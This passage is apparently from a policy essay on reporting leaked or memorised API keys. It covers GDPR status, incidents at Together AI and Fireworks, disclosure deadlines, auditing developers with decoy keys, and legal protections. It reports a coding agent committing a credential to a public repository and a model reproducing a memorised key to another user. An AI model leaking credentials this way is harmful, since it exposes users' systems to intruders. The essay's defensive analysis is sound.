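In a 2023 case between a German association of car-parts dealers and the truck maker Scania, the EU's Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to a person. It can then be personal data indirectly for the company that supplies it to them, even if that company could not make the link. By the same reasoning, Dana's key probably becomes personal data when the developer sends it to Nimbus. The answer is less certain for a key that is only stored in the developer's index, because the court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data may be personal for one company and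 not for another. A key that belongs to a company's server and isn't tied to any individual probably isn't personal data.

Many GitHub usernames identify a person, so the developer should treat a link that contains a username as personal data from the start.

This doesn't forbid reporting. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data for its own or others' legitimate interests, unless the individual's interests outweigh them, and its recitals recognise network security as a legitimate interest. Cancelling a key that strangers can use is also in Dana's interest. The developer would have to limit the report to what Nimbus needs, so it shouldn't include any of Omar's conversation.

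### Keys from users' private sessions

Dana's own tool may also copy the key out of Dana's `.env` file. In that case, Dana gave the key to the AI developer in confidence, and the developer may have promised not to pass it on. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review the content. Sending a key from such a session to Nimbus would be hard to reconcile with that promise and might break it.

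It might also break the law. When a business buys an AI service in the EU, the developer usually acts as a processor under the GDPR, so it may handle personal data only on the customer's instructions. In the US, the Stored Communications Act limits when companies that carry or store communications for the public may disclose the contents without the user's consent. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model.

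The developer can avoid most of these difficulties by warning Dana. A scanner that runs while the developer processes the request can add a warning to the reply without storing anything or notifying an outsider. If the developer promises not to retain prompts, it can't keep a record of earlier matches on its servers, so comparing later output with those matches would require storing their hashes on Dana's computer.

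An incident at Together AI, another inference provider, shows what can happen to keys in stored prompts. Together AI's notice to customers, *Security event* (2026), concerns a subset of prompts submitted to one of its services in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that it had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private Hugging Face repository. One of its coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to a public GitHub project. The company's scanner detected the credential and somebody reverted the commit, but an intruder had already taken the credential and used it to download the samples.

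The headline simplifies this a little. The agent leaked a key, and a person or program outside the company used it to take the prompts. No model reproduced anything from its training data, and Together AI's default settings in July allowed it to store prompts but not to train on customers' data.

The intruder searched the samples for credentials and tested whether they worked. Five of the credentials it tested were decoys that Dragos had planted. Whether the samples also contained real credentials was still under review in late November, and the company said it would contact affected customers directly. It has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and started checking all pull requests for credentials.

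Contacting customers is the right first step, because they know which of their systems use the keys. SecurityWeek describes similar advice from Braintrust, whose tools store customers' keys to AI services. After a breach, Braintrust told customers to revoke the stored keys, create new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change had worked.

But a company can't always tell whose conversation it has lost. The data stolen from the inference provider Fireworks AI in October 2026 included chat transcripts from the workplace software Notion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that most of the transcripts were unattributable. Removing users' names protects their privacy, but it also means that nobody knows whom to warn after a theft. If one of those transcripts contained Dana's key, Nimbus could identify Dana even though Notion and Fireworks could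 not. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks notified its affected customers and was revoking compromised credentials, but Notion can't pass a notice on to a user it can't identify.

Sessions that a company saves for training carry the same risk. According to the blogger Foma (2026), the thieves who broke into Fireworks copied coding session records belonging to Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. Cursor's terms let it train on those sessions, and a small number contained unredacted credentials. Foma writes that the thieves used these to reach other services and eventually Cursor's internal systems. This is a secondary account, but the mechanism is simple. A tool that works with real keys leaves them in its logs, and a developer that saves those logs for training ends up with a private collection of live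 credentials.

If the key hasn't reached anyone who shouldn't have it, a private warning to Dana is enough. Once an intruder has copied it, or a model trained on the session has shown it to Omar, confidentiality is already broken and waiting for Dana to answer could be harmful. The Hacker News reports that in the Dragos experiment, one thief tried some stolen keys within hours and attempted to create new users to keep access. Developers could settle the legal question in advance by asking customers to agree that a demonstrably leaked key may be reported to its issuer.

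### How AI developers report other people's software flaws

AI developers already report software flaws to strangers when their models find them. SemiAnalysis' *most neoclouds suck at security* describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak discover new flaws in widely used programs, build working attacks to demonstrate them and publish the details in the public vulnerability catalogue. So the companies have staff who can contact an unprepared organisation and persuade it to fix a problem.

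Their published rules differ mainly on deadlines. OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy of June 2025 sets no deadline by default, so that software makers have as much time as they need. Anthropic's 2026 policy for flaws that Claude finds sets a default of 90 days before publication. Google's Project Zero also allows 90 days. If a fix arrives within that time, it waits 30 more days for users to install it. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the company and product within a week of reporting a flaw. The trial also covers flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI bug-hunting system.

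These policies deal with flaws in code, and none clearly covers a working key that the company's own model has memorised. Their timetables would not suit such a key either, since a software maker may need weeks to write and test a repair, but an issuer can cancel a key in seconds. The need for publication also differs, because everyone who uses a program needs to know about its flaws, while only Dana and Nimbus need to know about Dana's key.

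The larger difference is that reporting a flaw Claude found in somebody else's program makes Claude look good, while reporting a key it memorised from somebody else's program is embarrassing. The companies' good record on flaws therefore shows that they could do the work of reporting keys, but it doesn't show that they would be equally forthcoming about them.

### Making it easier to report than to stay silent

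A developer could commit to reporting deadlines, such as one hour for a key from private data that its tool has shown to a stranger and one week for old keys from public files. Each deadline should run from when the scanner matches the string. If it runs from when an employee confirms the match, the company can extend it by assigning nobody to check. The commitment also has to include searching the corpus before each training run, because a deadline never starts for a developer that doesn't scan.

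Published counts would help outsiders check a developer's reporting if the developer also published how much it searched. Suppose one developer scans 100 million responses and reports 60 live keys, while another scans one million and reports three. The second has the higher rate, at 3 live keys per million responses compared with 0.6, even though the first reported twenty times as many. A developer that scans nothing can truthfully report zero. Issuers could also publish their own totals for each developer, which would make it much harder for developers to leave cases out.

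An outside auditor could test whether the developer reports what it finds. The auditor searches part of the corpus independently, picks some keys that the developer's scanner should also have recognised, and asks the issuers whether reports about them arrived. If the developer has been withholding a fifth of its reports at random, the chance that a sample of 20 keys shows no gap is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%

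A small audit would therefore catch even fairly modest dishonesty. It would work less well if the developer withheld only its most embarrassing cases, so the auditor should choose some keys deliberately, including ones that a released model is likely to repeat.

Auditors without access to the corpus could borrow the method that Dragos used. With an issuer's help, they could publish decoy keys in public code, wait for AI developers to collect them and see who reports them. The wait might last many months, and the decoys would have to look like ordinary keys. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter is already adapting the Dragos method to test providers continuously, and that endpoints that lost their no-retention status must pass validation before they get it back. OpenRouter can insist on this because it controls which providers get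 its customers' requests. Large businesses that buy coding tools could put similar conditions in their contracts.

A developer that fears lawsuits may prefer to report through an intermediary that hides its name. The clearing house described earlier could do this if several developers used it, but if only one did, every issuer would know where the reports came from. A court could still order the intermediary to reveal its records. Hiding the developer's name would also leave Dana with no way to learn whose model had repeated the key.

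Aviation has had a version of this arrangement since 1976. US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else studies the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, has bound itself not to use those reports for punishment unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA makes a good intermediary because it has no power to punish pilots and runs no airline. GitHub is less suited to that role because it has its own coding tool.

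The promise about punishment probably matters as much as the anonymity, and AI developers have no equivalent promise. The nearest thing in US courts is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops a plaintiff from using a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence. If Dana sued over a theft, a developer might argue that its report to Nimbus was such a repair. The rule would be little help in a copyright case, where the plaintiff would use the report to prove copying.

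A narrow protection could make a developer's report to an issuer inadmissible as evidence of what a model had memorised, provided the developer sent it by a set deadline. Plaintiffs could still prove memorisation by other means, and Dana could still sue for losses from a theft. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the protection would remove most of the $105,000 that discouraged the developer from searching, leaving the $5,000 cost of the search. It would need legislation, at least in the US, and no legislature appears to be considering such a rule for credentials found in training data.
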